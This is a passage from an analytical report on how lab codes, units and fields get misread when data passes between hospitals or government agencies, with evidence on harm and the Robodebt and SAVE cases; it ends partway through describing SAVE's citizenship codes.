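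Results in mg/dL and mmol/L have different codes because their property parts differ, as Banning points out in *LOINC*, an article for laboratory staff. But the property does not specify the size of the unit. Nanograms per millilitre and micrograms per millilitre are both mass per volume, so they share a code even though the numbers differ by a factor of a thousand.

A LOINC code includes the method only when the type of method has an important effect on how doctors interpret the result. In practice LOINC follows what laboratories already do, so most chemistry codes omit the method. Codes that include it give only a broad type. According to Canada Health Infoway, which supports digital health records in Canada, the code never includes the instrument or details such as which arm the sample came from. The reference range, the name of the laboratory and the exact method belong in other fields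 of the message.

This division is deliberate, because no single name could cover every variation in method and chemicals. LOINC codes are meant to identify a result, not to transmit everything about it. This works as long as the other fields arrive with the code and someone reads them.

### How laboratories end up with different codes

The activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT) measures how many seconds a sample takes to clot under set conditions. In a 2018 survey, most laboratories gave its code as 14979-9, which specifies platelet-poor plasma, the liquid left after a centrifuge removes the blood cells. Others gave 3173-2, which describes the sample only as blood. Hung Luu, a pathologist in Dallas, told the magazine CAP Today that the second choice was not technically wrong, just more general. But a database that groups results by code will separate the two. An agent that requested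 only 14979-9 results from a hospital could receive an incomplete history and no error message.

For *A Survey of LOINC Code Selection Practices* (2020), Michelle Stram and colleagues sent questions about ten common tests to 1,916 US and Canadian laboratories in the College of American Pathologists' quality programmes for clotting and heart tests. Only 90 replied, and about a third of those did not use LOINC. The replies contained 275 codes, of which 54 (19.6%) were wrong. The most common errors were in the property and the specimen (27 codes each) and the substance (22 codes), and some codes had more than one error. Some laboratories had chosen the code for a different clotting test, and others had chosen the code for a whole panel instead of a single result.

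Two of the wrong codes, 5934-2 and 12345-1, do not exist. Both have the wrong check digit, so software could have rejected them on entry. Code 5934-2 is one digit away from 5964-2, a real code for another clotting test, the prothrombin time. The other 52 codes exist and would pass such a check, just as VA's wrong drug identifiers did.

The survey shows that laboratories choose wrong codes, but it does not reliably show how often. Over 95% of the laboratories did not answer, and those that did may have been unusually careful about coding or unusually troubled by it. *Encoding laboratory testing data*, a study of only five laboratories, found mismatches in 136 of 331 codes (41%).

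Local names can be more misleading. Banning describes a project that mapped 14,802 result fields from five hospital groups to LOINC. One laboratory's "Lyme Disease Antibody" and another's "Lyme Disease Serology" sound like the same test, but they detect different types of antibody and report them differently. The mapping produced 4,051 distinct codes, 52% of which came from only one group. Many of these must have been tests that the other groups did not offer, but others may have been ordinary tests for which one laboratory had picked an unusual code. The count does not show how many were of each kind.

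The number of codes also makes some simple questions hard to answer. W. Scott Campbell, who directs pathology informatics at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, told CAP Today that LOINC has more than 600 codes for glucose in serum. A program needs the whole list to find out whether a diabetic patient has had any blood sugar test. LOINC publishes a hierarchy that groups codes by substance, which should help. But searching by substance also returns glucose levels from two hours after a sugary drink, and the program must not treat these as fasting levels.

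### Nine tests between Omaha and Dallas

Luu and Campbell later followed nine common tests between their own hospitals, the University of Nebraska Medical Center in Omaha and Children's Health in Dallas. As Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, they created the same fictional patient in both EHRs, entered results, and sent them to the other hospital over a widely used exchange platform. This was a favourable case, because both hospitals use the same company's EHR and that company also built the platform. Even so, some information disappeared at each stage:

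1. **From the instrument to the laboratory's software.** The team could examine these messages only in Omaha, where they used an in-house vocabulary. Omaha's laboratory software displayed the method but not the source of the specimen.
2. **From the laboratory's software to the hospital's own EHR.** The EHR displayed the specimen source, but the method and instrument were now missing. This was true in both hospitals, and doctors there have no access to the laboratory's software. Omaha also used one version of the HL7 format for orders and another for results.
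3. **From one EHR to the other.** The receiving EHR displayed each result in two places. A summary of the visit included the specimen source and had an empty field for the method. The laboratory tab, which lists results line by line, had neither. Each result also had a new order number that did not match the original.

The missing specimen matters most for infections. A positive herpes test from a skin sore is usually a minor finding, but a positive test from the fluid around the brain can mean a life-threatening infection. A program could in principle recover the specimen type from the LOINC code, but in the Stram survey the specimen was one of the parts of the code that laboratories most often got wrong. And if a doctor has tested several sores, the code will not show which one was positive.

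The transfer preserved units and reference ranges, but these often already differed between the hospitals. The values below are averages for each hospital's type of instrument, from a College of American Pathologists programme in which many laboratories measure portions of the same sample. Reference ranges are in brackets.

| Test | Omaha | Dallas | LOINC codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer | 278.7 ng/mL (below 500) | 0.368 µg/mL (0–0.50) | Both 48065-7 |
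| High-sensitivity troponin I | 14 pg/mL (below 21) | 44.1 pg/mL (up to 45) | 89579-7 and 10839-9 |
| Ammonia | 419.7 µmol/L (11–32) | 425 µmol/L (23–46) | Both 1839-0 |
| Haemoglobin A1c | 5.92% (4.0–6.0) | 5.74% (below 5.7) | 55454-3 and 4548-4 |
| Prothrombin time | 11.61 s (9.9–13.7) | 13.44 s (12–15.2) | 5964-2 and 5902-2 |
| aPTT | 28.2 s (22.0–36.0) | 29.8 s (21.3–38.8) | Both 14979-9 |

D-dimer is a fragment of dissolved blood clots, and doctors use a low level to rule out a dangerous clot. If someone in Dallas reads Omaha's 278.7 as micrograms, the result appears to be more than 500 times the limit, which is obviously wrong. The opposite error is harder to notice. If a Dallas patient has a D-dimer of 5 µg/mL, ten times the limit, a reader in Omaha who assumes nanograms will see a normal result and may conclude that the patient has no clot. Omaha's normal range is anything below 500,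 with no lower limit, so a 5 would not look suspicious.

Both views that the team compared showed the unit. But the EHR also has a spreadsheet-like screen that hides units and ranges until the user points at a value, and hospitals can set it to show outside results on the same line as their own. An agent that reads the underlying fields would have the unit without hovering, so it could do better on this point than a hurried doctor.

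For three of these six tests, the two hospitals used different codes. Dallas had coded its high-sensitivity troponin test as an ordinary one. Omaha used a retired code for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and its code for prothrombin time listed the wrong specimen.

Correcting the codes would not make the numbers comparable. A troponin level of 44.1 pg/mL is just within the normal range in Dallas but more than twice Omaha's limit, so a doctor who applied Omaha's range might suspect a heart attack. An Omaha result of 30 is high, but a doctor using the Dallas range would consider it normal. If Dallas corrected its code, both results would carry 89579-7, and software could no longer tell from the codes that the tests differ.

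The haemoglobin A1c result for the same material was lower in Dallas than in Omaha, 5.74% against 5.92%, yet it counts as slightly high in Dallas and normal in Omaha. For ammonia, the two instruments give nearly the same results, but 40 µmol/L would be high in Omaha and normal in Dallas. Part of that difference may be due to the patients, since the Dallas hospital treats children.

The table probably exaggerates some of the differences. LOINC's developers considered using data from the same College of American Pathologists programme to decide which methods needed separate codes. They gave up the idea because many of the apparent differences came from the artificial test material and did not occur in patients' serum. For troponin, though, the hospitals' own upper limits differ by a factor of about two, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

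Other laboratories treat that difference as real. *Implementation of High Sensitivity Troponin I* (2025), an Alberta Precision Laboratories bulletin about new tests at a Canadian cancer hospital, warned that doctors cannot compare the hospital's results with those from the university hospital that runs the tests when the cancer hospital's laboratory is closed. Doctors look for a heart attack partly by checking whether troponin rises between two samples. If the laboratory closes between the first sample and the second, an apparent rise may come from the change of instrument.

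Some tests are interchangeable. The two hospitals' results for a common panel of blood chemistry were comparable because the manufacturers had calibrated their instruments to the same reference material. Stram, Gigliotti and colleagues (2020) note in a review of LOINC that two tests may rightly share a code and still not be equivalent, so a reader cannot tell from the code whether results are comparable. An agent plotting one patient's results from several hospitals therefore needs to know which tests manufacturers have harmonised, and it should keep each laboratory's results separate for the others.

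US rules do little to prevent these losses. Federal law requires a laboratory's report to include the units and, where appropriate, the specimen's source. But this requirement generally applies only until the report reaches the first system that receives it, usually the hospital's own EHR, and not to the exchange between hospitals.

### Units in ten German hospitals

Research projects that pool data from many hospitals run into the same variation on a larger scale. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues, 2026) describes POLAR_MI, a German project on the risks of taking several medicines at once, which covered 788,127 hospital encounters at ten university hospitals. To protect privacy, each hospital ran the central analysts' programs on its own FHIR data and sent back only summary results. Because the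 analysts never saw patients' records, their programs had to handle every way a hospital might write a unit.

Each LOINC code had a recommended unit, but hospitals did not have to use it. They could also give the unit in machine-readable form, human-readable form, or both. Some wrote "ml" and others "mL", and one concentration unit appeared as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL⁻¹". A program that accepts only one spelling of a unit would discard results that a person would recognize as equivalent, and those patients would appear untested.

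Ignoring spaces and capital letters when matching units can create a new error. Kesselmeier and colleagues mention "G/L", a unit for blood cell counts that means billions per litre. A program that ignores capitals would read it as grams per litre. It is safer to translate each local spelling into UCUM, a standard notation for units in which "G/L" becomes "10^9/L". Someone who knows the local laboratory has to do this, because the letters alone do not show what the laboratory meant.

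In some records the number did not fit the stated unit. The team often noticed this during the analysis and told the hospital, but the paper does not include a count of these cases. The researchers concede that coding and spelling errors are hard or impossible to find when nobody at the centre sees individual records. They presumably caught only the obvious errors, and one as small as the magnesium error, which changes a number by a factor of 1.2, could easily have stayed in the data.

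Pooled results also contain values of the wrong type. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data* (2024), another study of German FHIR data, found words or codes in fields where the LOINC code calls for a number. Usually a hospital had marked the measurement as invalid, sometimes with an in-house code that other hospitals would not recognise. A researcher who only wants to count eligible patients can skip such records, but a doctor or an agent deciding on treatment needs to know that a laboratory attempted the test and that it failed.

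### The dispute over LOINC and safety

In 2020, specialists argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* over whether LOINC makes the exchange of results safer or more dangerous. McKnight, Wilson and colleagues had started the argument in *Effective coding is key* (2019) by urging the World Health Organization (WHO) to add LOINC codes to its list of essential diagnostic tests. They wrote that the codes would let patients in poorer countries compare prices for the same test at different laboratories. The codes would also help laboratories exchange data, because nobody would have to match their tests by hand when connecting their systems.

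Carter, de Baca and colleagues (2020) objected in a letter titled *Use of LOINC for interoperability between organisations poses a risk to safety*. Their main evidence was the Stram survey. McKnight, Wilson and colleagues (2020) replied under the same title. According to the reply, Carter's group wanted experts in laboratory medicine to map tests by hand.

McKnight and colleagues accepted that LOINC is complex, but blamed the complexity of laboratory medicine. They agreed that people without training should not choose codes, and argued that this was a reason to print the right ones in the WHO list. They doubted that a survey with a 4.7% response rate could support such a strong conclusion. They wrote that exchanging results without codes is also risky, because test names are highly ambiguous. And the experts Carter's group had in mind are rare in poorer countries.

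Both groups included people with a stake in the answer. Stram, Luu and Campbell signed Carter's letter, and Campbell had helped develop a way to combine LOINC with SNOMED CT. Banning, who signed the reply, was affiliated with LOINC.

The 90 replies are enough to establish that Carter's group was right that laboratories assign wrong codes. But the group asked about codes and did not follow any patients. Showing that LOINC itself adds to the danger would require comparing it with the alternatives, for example by having the same laboratories exchange results under local names or SNOMED CT codes and counting the errors. Neither side had such a comparison. In Milius (2021), *Safety & LOINC for inter-organizational interoperability?*, an online discussion among people who work with FHIR, Bob Milius took the letter to mean that LOINC is riskier than other code systems, and was not convinced. Grahame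 Grieve, one of the creators of FHIR, answered that any communication between organisations is a risk if it is not done right.

The other side's weakest claim is from 2019, that laboratories could skip the manual checks. In their reply, McKnight and colleagues wrote that their project in Kenya had not used codes in isolation and that they did not recommend doing so. This is hard to reconcile with connecting laboratories by code alone. Banning's article had already warned against asking the code "to carry the full burden of identification". Printing codes in the WHO list would reduce wrong choices, but it would not help with two troponin tests that correctly share a code and give different numbers.

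Whether a shared code is enough depends largely on how the reader will use the result. It is enough for a patient comparing prices, who needs only roughly the same test. A doctor checking whether troponin has risen since yesterday also needs to know the laboratory and the method.

Regulators have continued to adopt LOINC. Under the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Requirements for Information Communication and Reporting* (2026), laboratories must include at least one LOINC identifier in an electronic report where one is available. The wording allows laboratories to include their own code as well, which a receiver can compare with the LOINC code if the LOINC code looks wrong.

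### From lost information to a wrong report

None of this shows that a mismatched code or unit has injured anyone. Luu and colleagues explain how a doctor could misdiagnose a heart attack from another laboratory's troponin result, but their patient was fictional. For this to injure a real patient, the doctor would have to overlook that laboratory's range, believe the number despite the patient's symptoms, and act on it before anyone repeated the test.

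A doctor in China received a patient's test result with the wrong unit. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the patient, a 35-year-old woman who was 38 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure. Her doctor ordered a measurement of the total protein in a day's urine because high blood pressure together with protein in the urine can be a sign of a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

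The laboratory's instrument measured protein in mg/dL, and the laboratory software multiplied each result by 0.01 to convert it to g/L. This patient's sample contained more protein than the instrument could measure reliably, so the instrument added a warning letter and sent "456.56F". The software could not process this as a number and skipped the conversion. A staff member deleted the F, and the laboratory reported 456.56 g/L, which would have meant almost 548 grams of protein in 1.2 litres of urine.

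The physician questioned the result because it did not fit the patient's condition. Staff then repeated the same procedure, got 460.60 with the same warning letter, and concluded that the first result was right because the two differed by less than 1%. They did not report the problem to the quality supervisor until a week later. After the laboratory diluted the sample further, the result was 5.30 g/L. The patient's urine protein was about 35 times the normal limit, but the value originally reported was roughly a hundred times too high.

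The fault would have been easy to miss in routine testing because it affected only samples with so much protein that the instrument added the warning letter. Repeating the measurement did not help, since the second run had the same fault. But the laboratory already had another result to compare with the figure it reported. A single urine sample from the same patient had contained 2.84 g/L, about 160 times less.

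## How often mismatches reach and harm patients

A smaller error than the one in the Chinese urine result might have gone unnoticed, and single cases don't show how often that happens. Most attempts to count such errors start from incident reports, the short accounts hospital staff file after a mistake, a near miss or the discovery of a hazard.

### 209 reports out of 1.7 million

Adams and colleagues searched 1.735 million incident reports, dated 2009 to 2016, from Pennsylvania's patient safety reporting system and a large hospital group in the Mid-Atlantic US. The people who filed them had marked 2,625 as involving health IT. Three reviewers read these and kept the 209 that explicitly described a problem between an EHR and another system. Those 209 were 8% of the health IT reports and about one in 8,300 of all reports.

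| Clinical area | Reports | Reached the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 60 (29%) | 42 (70%) |
| Laboratory | 55 (26%) | 33 (60%) |
| Radiology | 43 (21%) | 22 (51%) |
| Devices, such as glucose meters | 22 (11%) | 7 (32%) |
| Other, such as billing or meals | 29 (14%) | 12 (41%) |

In the first three areas, 107 of the 158 reports (68%) concerned information entering the EHR, such as a test result, and 51 concerned information the EHR sent out, such as an order. Of all 209 problems, 62% arose within one organisation, 18% arose between organisations, and the rest were unclear. Adams and colleagues were surprised that most arose within one organisation, but a hospital's own systems probably exchange far more messages with each other than with outside systems, and its staff can more easily check both ends of an internal connection.

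Five of the reports (2%) described an error that harmed the patient. Another 111 (53%) described errors that reached the patient without doing harm, 55 (26%) described errors that did not reach the patient, and 38 (18%) described a hazard that someone noticed before anything happened. With only five cases of harm, the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

None of these figures measures the rate of semantic mismatches. The 209 include orders and results that never arrived, as in both examples that Adams and colleagues print. They don't separately count values that arrived and were misread. Their selection rule also makes such cases harder to find, because a report had to mention a second system to be included. A nurse who gives a wrong dose because of a misread unit may not know that another system played a part, and would report a medication error. The study also excluded problems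 between two parts of the same EHR product, so it probably would not have counted VA's conflicting order statuses.

Adams and colleagues thought that staff rarely overlook the role of IT. They cited an analysis of two other reporting systems, in which about 98.8% of the reports were correctly coded as unrelated to IT. But if the other 1.2% were IT incidents that nobody had marked, the same share of the unmarked reports in this study would be about 20,800 missed incidents, eight times the number of reports the reviewers read.

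### A drug reaction recorded at another hospital

Patients can be gravely harmed when information arrives too late, even if nobody misreads a field. *The Risks of Absent Interoperability* (Reider, 2015) discusses a 47-year-old man who came to an emergency department with pain and fever. He had been to four hospitals in the past few weeks and had left one of them that morning. Doctors diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and gave him two antibiotics, including piperacillin-tazobactam, a relative of penicillin.

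On admission the man reported no medication allergies, and staff recorded none. He did mention "a reaction to a transfusion" in which "my white cells were attacking my red cells and my heart stopped". The following night he had massive haemolysis (bursting of red blood cells) and his heart stopped. The lack of oxygen left him in a vegetative state. Later that day, the records the hospital had requested from three other hospitals arrived. One showed that the same antibiotic had caused haemolysis and a cardiac arrest a month earlier.

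The decisive record was missing when the doctors chose the drug, so this was not a semantic mismatch. But their entry, "No medication allergies", could have caused one. It meant that the patient had named none and that other hospitals had not yet answered. The next hospital to receive it would probably have read it as confirmation that the patient had no medication allergies.

Even if the record had arrived earlier, it might not have protected him. Reider points out that the US has no national patient identifier, so staff would first have had to confirm that the record belonged to the same man. Then they would have had to decide what each allergy entry meant. Most clinicians would interpret a rash from amoxicillin as a penicillin allergy, but probably not diarrhoea from a related drug. If the record had listed both a rash from penicillin and haemolysis from piperacillin-tazobactam, the two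 entries might have looked redundant. Merging them into "penicillin allergy" would have removed the fact that the haemolysis nearly killed him.

### What malpractice claims can show

Most malpractice claims follow an injury, unlike most incident reports, which describe events that did no harm. In *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019) studied claims coded in 2012 and 2013 in a large US database. Of these, 248 involved health IT, under 1% of the total, and more than 80% of the 248 involved moderate or severe harm.

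This figure differs from the 2% in the incident reports mainly because cases enter the two collections in different ways. Few patients sue over an error that didn't harm them, so claims cannot show how often an IT error leads to injury. They do show that severe injuries happen. Of the 248 cases, 146 came from outpatient care, where a patient may not see a doctor again for months. Graber and colleagues concluded that the likelihood of harm depended more on the patient's situation than on the type of error.

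Health IT is a much broader category than semantic mismatch. CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records* covers claims from 2011 to 2015, and five factors account for half of the EHR cases: user error, incorrect information in the record, copied text, conversion problems and system problems. In one example that comes close to a mismatch, a patient complained of sudden chest pain and burning pain in the upper abdomen. The complaint field was too small for both, so the record contained only "epigastric pain", which means the abdominal pain. Doctors investigated the wrong problem, and the patient had a cardiac event. The shortened entry was an ordinary complaint, with no sign that half was missing. CRICO does not give the number of such cases.

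At another insurer, The Doctors Company, the share of claims with EHR factors rose from 0.9% between 2007 and mid-2014 to 1.6% (66 claims) over the next two and a half years, according to ECRI's *Are Medical Liability Claims for EHR-Related Errors Rising?* (2017). Hospitals and clinics were adopting EHRs quickly in those years, so the rise doesn't show that the software became more dangerous.

### Errors that nobody reports

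Hospitals fail to record even many obvious injuries. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether they had captured harm events that it had already identified among hospitalised Medicare patients. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events at 154 hospitals, 49% were absent from the hospital's systems, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

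An earlier HHS OIG report put the share captured at 14%. That report covered only incident reporting systems, while the newer one also counts other kinds of surveillance, so the difference doesn't prove that capture improved.

Silent errors are harder to find than these because the patient's chart contains the misread value, so the treatment looks sensible. If a doctor prescribes magnesium because of a misread unit, anyone who later reviews the chart will see a low result followed by an appropriate dose.

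Surveys turn up more problems than formal reports do. In December 2024, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues asked Swiss physicians whether anything in their record system had put a patient at risk in the past four weeks (*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, 2026). Of the 1,933 who completed the survey, 398 (20.6%) said yes. The paper gives 23.9%, perhaps because some people skipped the question. Half of the 398 had not reported the incident formally, and 17.6% had told nobody.

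Of the incidents that the Swiss physicians described, 34 were interoperability problems. At that rate, they would see about 440 a year, twice as many as Adams and colleagues found in several years of reports from a whole state and a hospital group. The comparison is rough because fewer than one in ten of the invited physicians took part, and those with a recent incident had more reason to answer. Still, a difference that large suggests that formal reports include only a small share of the incidents doctors notice.

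In one of the Swiss descriptions, the system's default unit for Fragmin, an injected blood thinner, was "pieces" instead of international units. Schwappach and colleagues classed this as a system error rather than an interoperability problem, so a researcher counting unit mismatches would have to reread every description.

When an error passes from one organisation to another, the people who notice it often don't routinely tell the people who caused it. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, describes a hospital that failed to send some of its discharge summaries for about a year, until a GP got in touch. The hospital then reviewed the unsent summaries and found several near misses and one patient who had been harmed. GPs told the investigators that they had noticed other missing summaries without informing the hospital. A wrong value that looks plausible can go uncorrected even longer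 than a missing summary, as VA's wrong drug identifiers did.

Some regions collect patient safety incident reports across organisations. *Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports* (Tuppurainen, Turunen and Haatainen, 2026) studied 1,225 reports that other providers sent to a Finnish university hospital from 2015 to 2021, or about 175 a year from the hospital's entire catchment area.

Jabin (2026) argues in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* that incident reports are one of the few practical ways to learn about rare, serious failures, many of which appear only after software is in daily use. These reports can show that a kind of error exists, but calculating its rate also requires knowing how many times it could have occurred.

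### Eleven thousand lost orders

No study reliably shows what share of semantic mismatches harm patients. Incident studies count injuries but not the values that systems exchanged or misread. Adams and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether medication interfaces fail at a higher rate than others or just carry more traffic. Studies of laboratory data count wrong codes and units, sometimes across billions of results, but do not follow the patients.

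The closest thing to a denominator comes from a different fault in VA's new EHR. When doctors in Spokane ordered a scan or an appointment, they chose a location from a drop-down list. If they chose a location that wasn't mapped to the service they were ordering, the EHR treated the order as successful but sent it to an "unknown queue" that nobody at the hospital could see. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) counts more than 11,000 such orders from October 2020 to June 2021. The fault was discovered because patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled.

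The problem began with a bad mapping and the doctor saw no failure message, although it was not a semantic mismatch because the orders never arrived. VA could list the orders concerned. Its reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and found 149 adverse events, rating 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one major case, a homeless patient at risk of suicide was never scheduled for psychiatric follow-up. He later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and had to be hospitalized.

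VA's "minor harm" means no injury and no additional care, which Adams and colleagues would have counted as no harm. Excluding minor harm leaves 54 events, or 4.2% of the assessments. If nobody outside the assessed group was harmed, that is about 0.5% of the lost orders. VA's deputy secretary argued that the radiology requests, 77% of the total, should not be counted because they were not really unfilled. VA OIG disagreed because staff had to deal with each one. Without the radiology requests, the 54 events would be about 2% of the remaining 2,512 orders, assuming none of the events involved radiology.

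All these percentages describe a fault that people were already repairing. Staff found the first lost orders within days of the EHR's launch and were told to cancel and re-enter each one by hand. If nobody had noticed the queue, more patients would have gone without care.

### Harmless, caught or never used

Low recorded harm may mean that most mismatches make no difference to treatment. It may also mean that staff and patients catch the dangerous ones. Let *c* be the share of mismatches that someone catches in time and *h* the share of uncaught ones that injure a patient. The share of all mismatches that cause injury is then

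(1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose 2% of mismatches injure a patient. People might be catching none of them, with only 2% dangerous. Or half of all mismatches might cause injury if missed, with people catching 96%. If an AI agent took over the work and caught nothing, the injury rate would stay at 2% in the first case and rise to 50% in the second.

Of the 116 reported errors that reached a patient, 111 did no damage, but this is only limited support for the harmless explanation because the reports include only errors that somebody noticed. Noticing an error may have prevented harm, for example if a nurse spotted the problem after the first wrong dose and prevented the second. Estimating *h* would require data on the errors that nobody noticed.

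Injury is also more common in some other accounts. *Information gaps across care interfaces in home care and patient safety incidents* reports a survey of home care staff in Finland. Of the 440 respondents who dealt with hospital discharges, 39% reported near misses in the past three months, 22% reported minor or moderate adverse events and 3.4% reported severe ones. These percentages are shares of staff, not of incidents, and they concern missing information more than misread information.

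Some direct evidence shows that people catch errors in their records. *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS* describes focus groups in England in which almost all participants had found wrong or incomplete information in their own records during appointments. They felt clinicians relied on them to double-check the records, and some were uneasy about this because they lacked the medical knowledge.

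A third explanation is that clinicians seldom rely on outside data. *Physician experiences of electronic health record interoperability and its practical impact* (Li, Lounsbury et al., 2025) reports a 2021 survey of doctors in England's National Health Service. Only 38% of those who answered the question could see information from outside their own workplace, and many said that poor connections between systems led them to repeat tests. A doctor who repeats a test cannot be misled by the other hospital's units. An agent that gathers results from many institutions would remove this accidental protection. Four in five of the doctors thought that poor interoperability could endanger patients, but this was an opinion, not a count of incidents. Only a third of the participants finished the survey.

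Researchers could measure *c* by planting errors in a simulated record. In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014), Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues gave 116 trainee doctors ten minutes with the record of a fictional intensive care patient. Each record contained 14 safety problems, and the trainees found about 39% of them. Only 21% noticed that an antibiotic dose was wrong for the patient's kidneys. A group of 25 took a second test after the researchers showed them what they had missed, and their average rose from about 40% to 63%.

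Anyone who looked in the right place on the screen could see those problems, whereas a semantic mismatch may leave no visible sign. On a real ward, though, several people get a chance to notice. Even experienced clinicians can miss errors. Medical Economics reports on a simulation in which all but one physician sent a fictional patient at least one AI-drafted message containing an error.

Repeating the Oregon trainees' test with planted unit, code and status mismatches would give a figure for *c*, and specialists could then judge how much harm each missed error would have done. Existing reports could also show how often staff caught near misses by chance. The form that Adams and colleagues worked from separates these from near misses that caregivers actively prevented, but the published results combine the two. If staff caught most near misses by chance, luck explains more of the low injury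 rate than checking does.

The best evidence on real patients would come from hospitals that discover a faulty mapping. They could list every patient it affected, including those for whom nobody had noticed a problem, and compare them with similar patients treated before the fault began or after it was fixed. If the patients whose mismatches went unnoticed did no worse, that kind of mismatch is mostly harmless. If they did much worse but were few, staff had been catching the other mismatches.

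## Automated decisions based on another agency's data

In a hospital, someone with medical training usually reads a record before acting on it, though nobody knows what share of mismatches clinicians catch. Two government programmes weakened or removed this kind of human review. Australia's Robodebt used income data from the tax office to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. In the US, the SAVE system has checked voters' citizenship against Social Security records since 2025. Robodebt applied a fixed formula and SAVE looks people up in databases, so neither was a language-model agent. But both relied on a field that another agency had collected for a different purpose, as an agent working across institutions would also have to do.

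### Robodebt: a year's income in 26 equal parts

Robodebt is the popular name for the Income Compliance Program of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's income figure covered a whole year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that software spread the yearly figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with each fortnightly report.

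Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
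| Income reported for benefits | No claim, so no report | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | No claim | A$200 |

In the second half of the year, the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit on that income would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or A$200, so the agency claims back A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights. The agency calculates a debt of A$5,200, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

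No plausibility check would reject these averages, because A$1,000 a fortnight is an ordinary wage and 26 times A$1,000 is exactly the total that the tax office recorded. But that total never contradicted the person's reports, because it only sets an upper limit on what they can have earned while on benefits. If someone claims for all 26 fortnights and reports A$10,000, a tax record of A$26,000 suggests that A$16,000 went unreported. Even then, it doesn't show which fortnights the money was earned in, and the size of the debt depends on that. The tax data gave the agency a reason to ask some people questions, but not enough information to calculate what they owed.

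Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. A student who graduates in November and starts a full-time job has a low income in the first half of the tax year and a high one in the second. Averaging moves part of the new salary back into the months when the student was on benefits.

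Of the five kinds of mismatch, this one concerns the time a value applies to. Unlike the hospital cases, it was deliberate. The agency knew the tax office's figure covered a year and chose to treat it as evidence about fortnights, so a clearer label or a better mapping would not have prevented the false debts.

### Proof from the recipients

Before Robodebt, tax data mainly helped staff decide whom to investigate. They could then ask an employer for pay records, which show what someone earned in each fortnight. The online version of the programme, which began in 2016, instead required recipients to explain any difference between the tax data and the income they had reported. If a recipient could not, or never saw the letter, the agency could calculate a debt using a fortnightly average of the income in the tax data.

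The automated process examined payments made to almost 900,000 people between 2010 and 2013, according to *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* (King, 2023). A casual worker in 2016 might therefore have needed payslips from three to six years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. Whiteford warned publicly about averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time as "they can't possibly have done that". The programme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's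 report. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry independent of the government, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She had expected to learn how such a method became part of a government scheme, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Her report made 57 recommendations. One was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. King describes another, that the government check whether the exchange of tax data was lawful.

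A court approved a further compensation settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The new payments affect about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, Parliament passed a law exempting the money from tax and income tests, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. Without the exemption, a lump sum for harm done years ago could have counted as current income and reduced someone's benefits again.

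### What the citizenship code in SAVE records

SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, originally let agencies check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. In May 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which include most Americans. States could now check their whole voter rolls in bulk.

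The fullest official account is the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). It defends SAVE, but its appendix includes the opinion of the judge who ruled against the system. The two documents together show how a query works:

1. A state uploads each voter's name, date of birth, and full or partial Social Security number.
2. SSA looks for a match and returns several fields, including a citizenship code. "A" means a US citizen, "B" a legal alien who may work, and "E" a foreign student with restricted permission to work. The code can also be blank.
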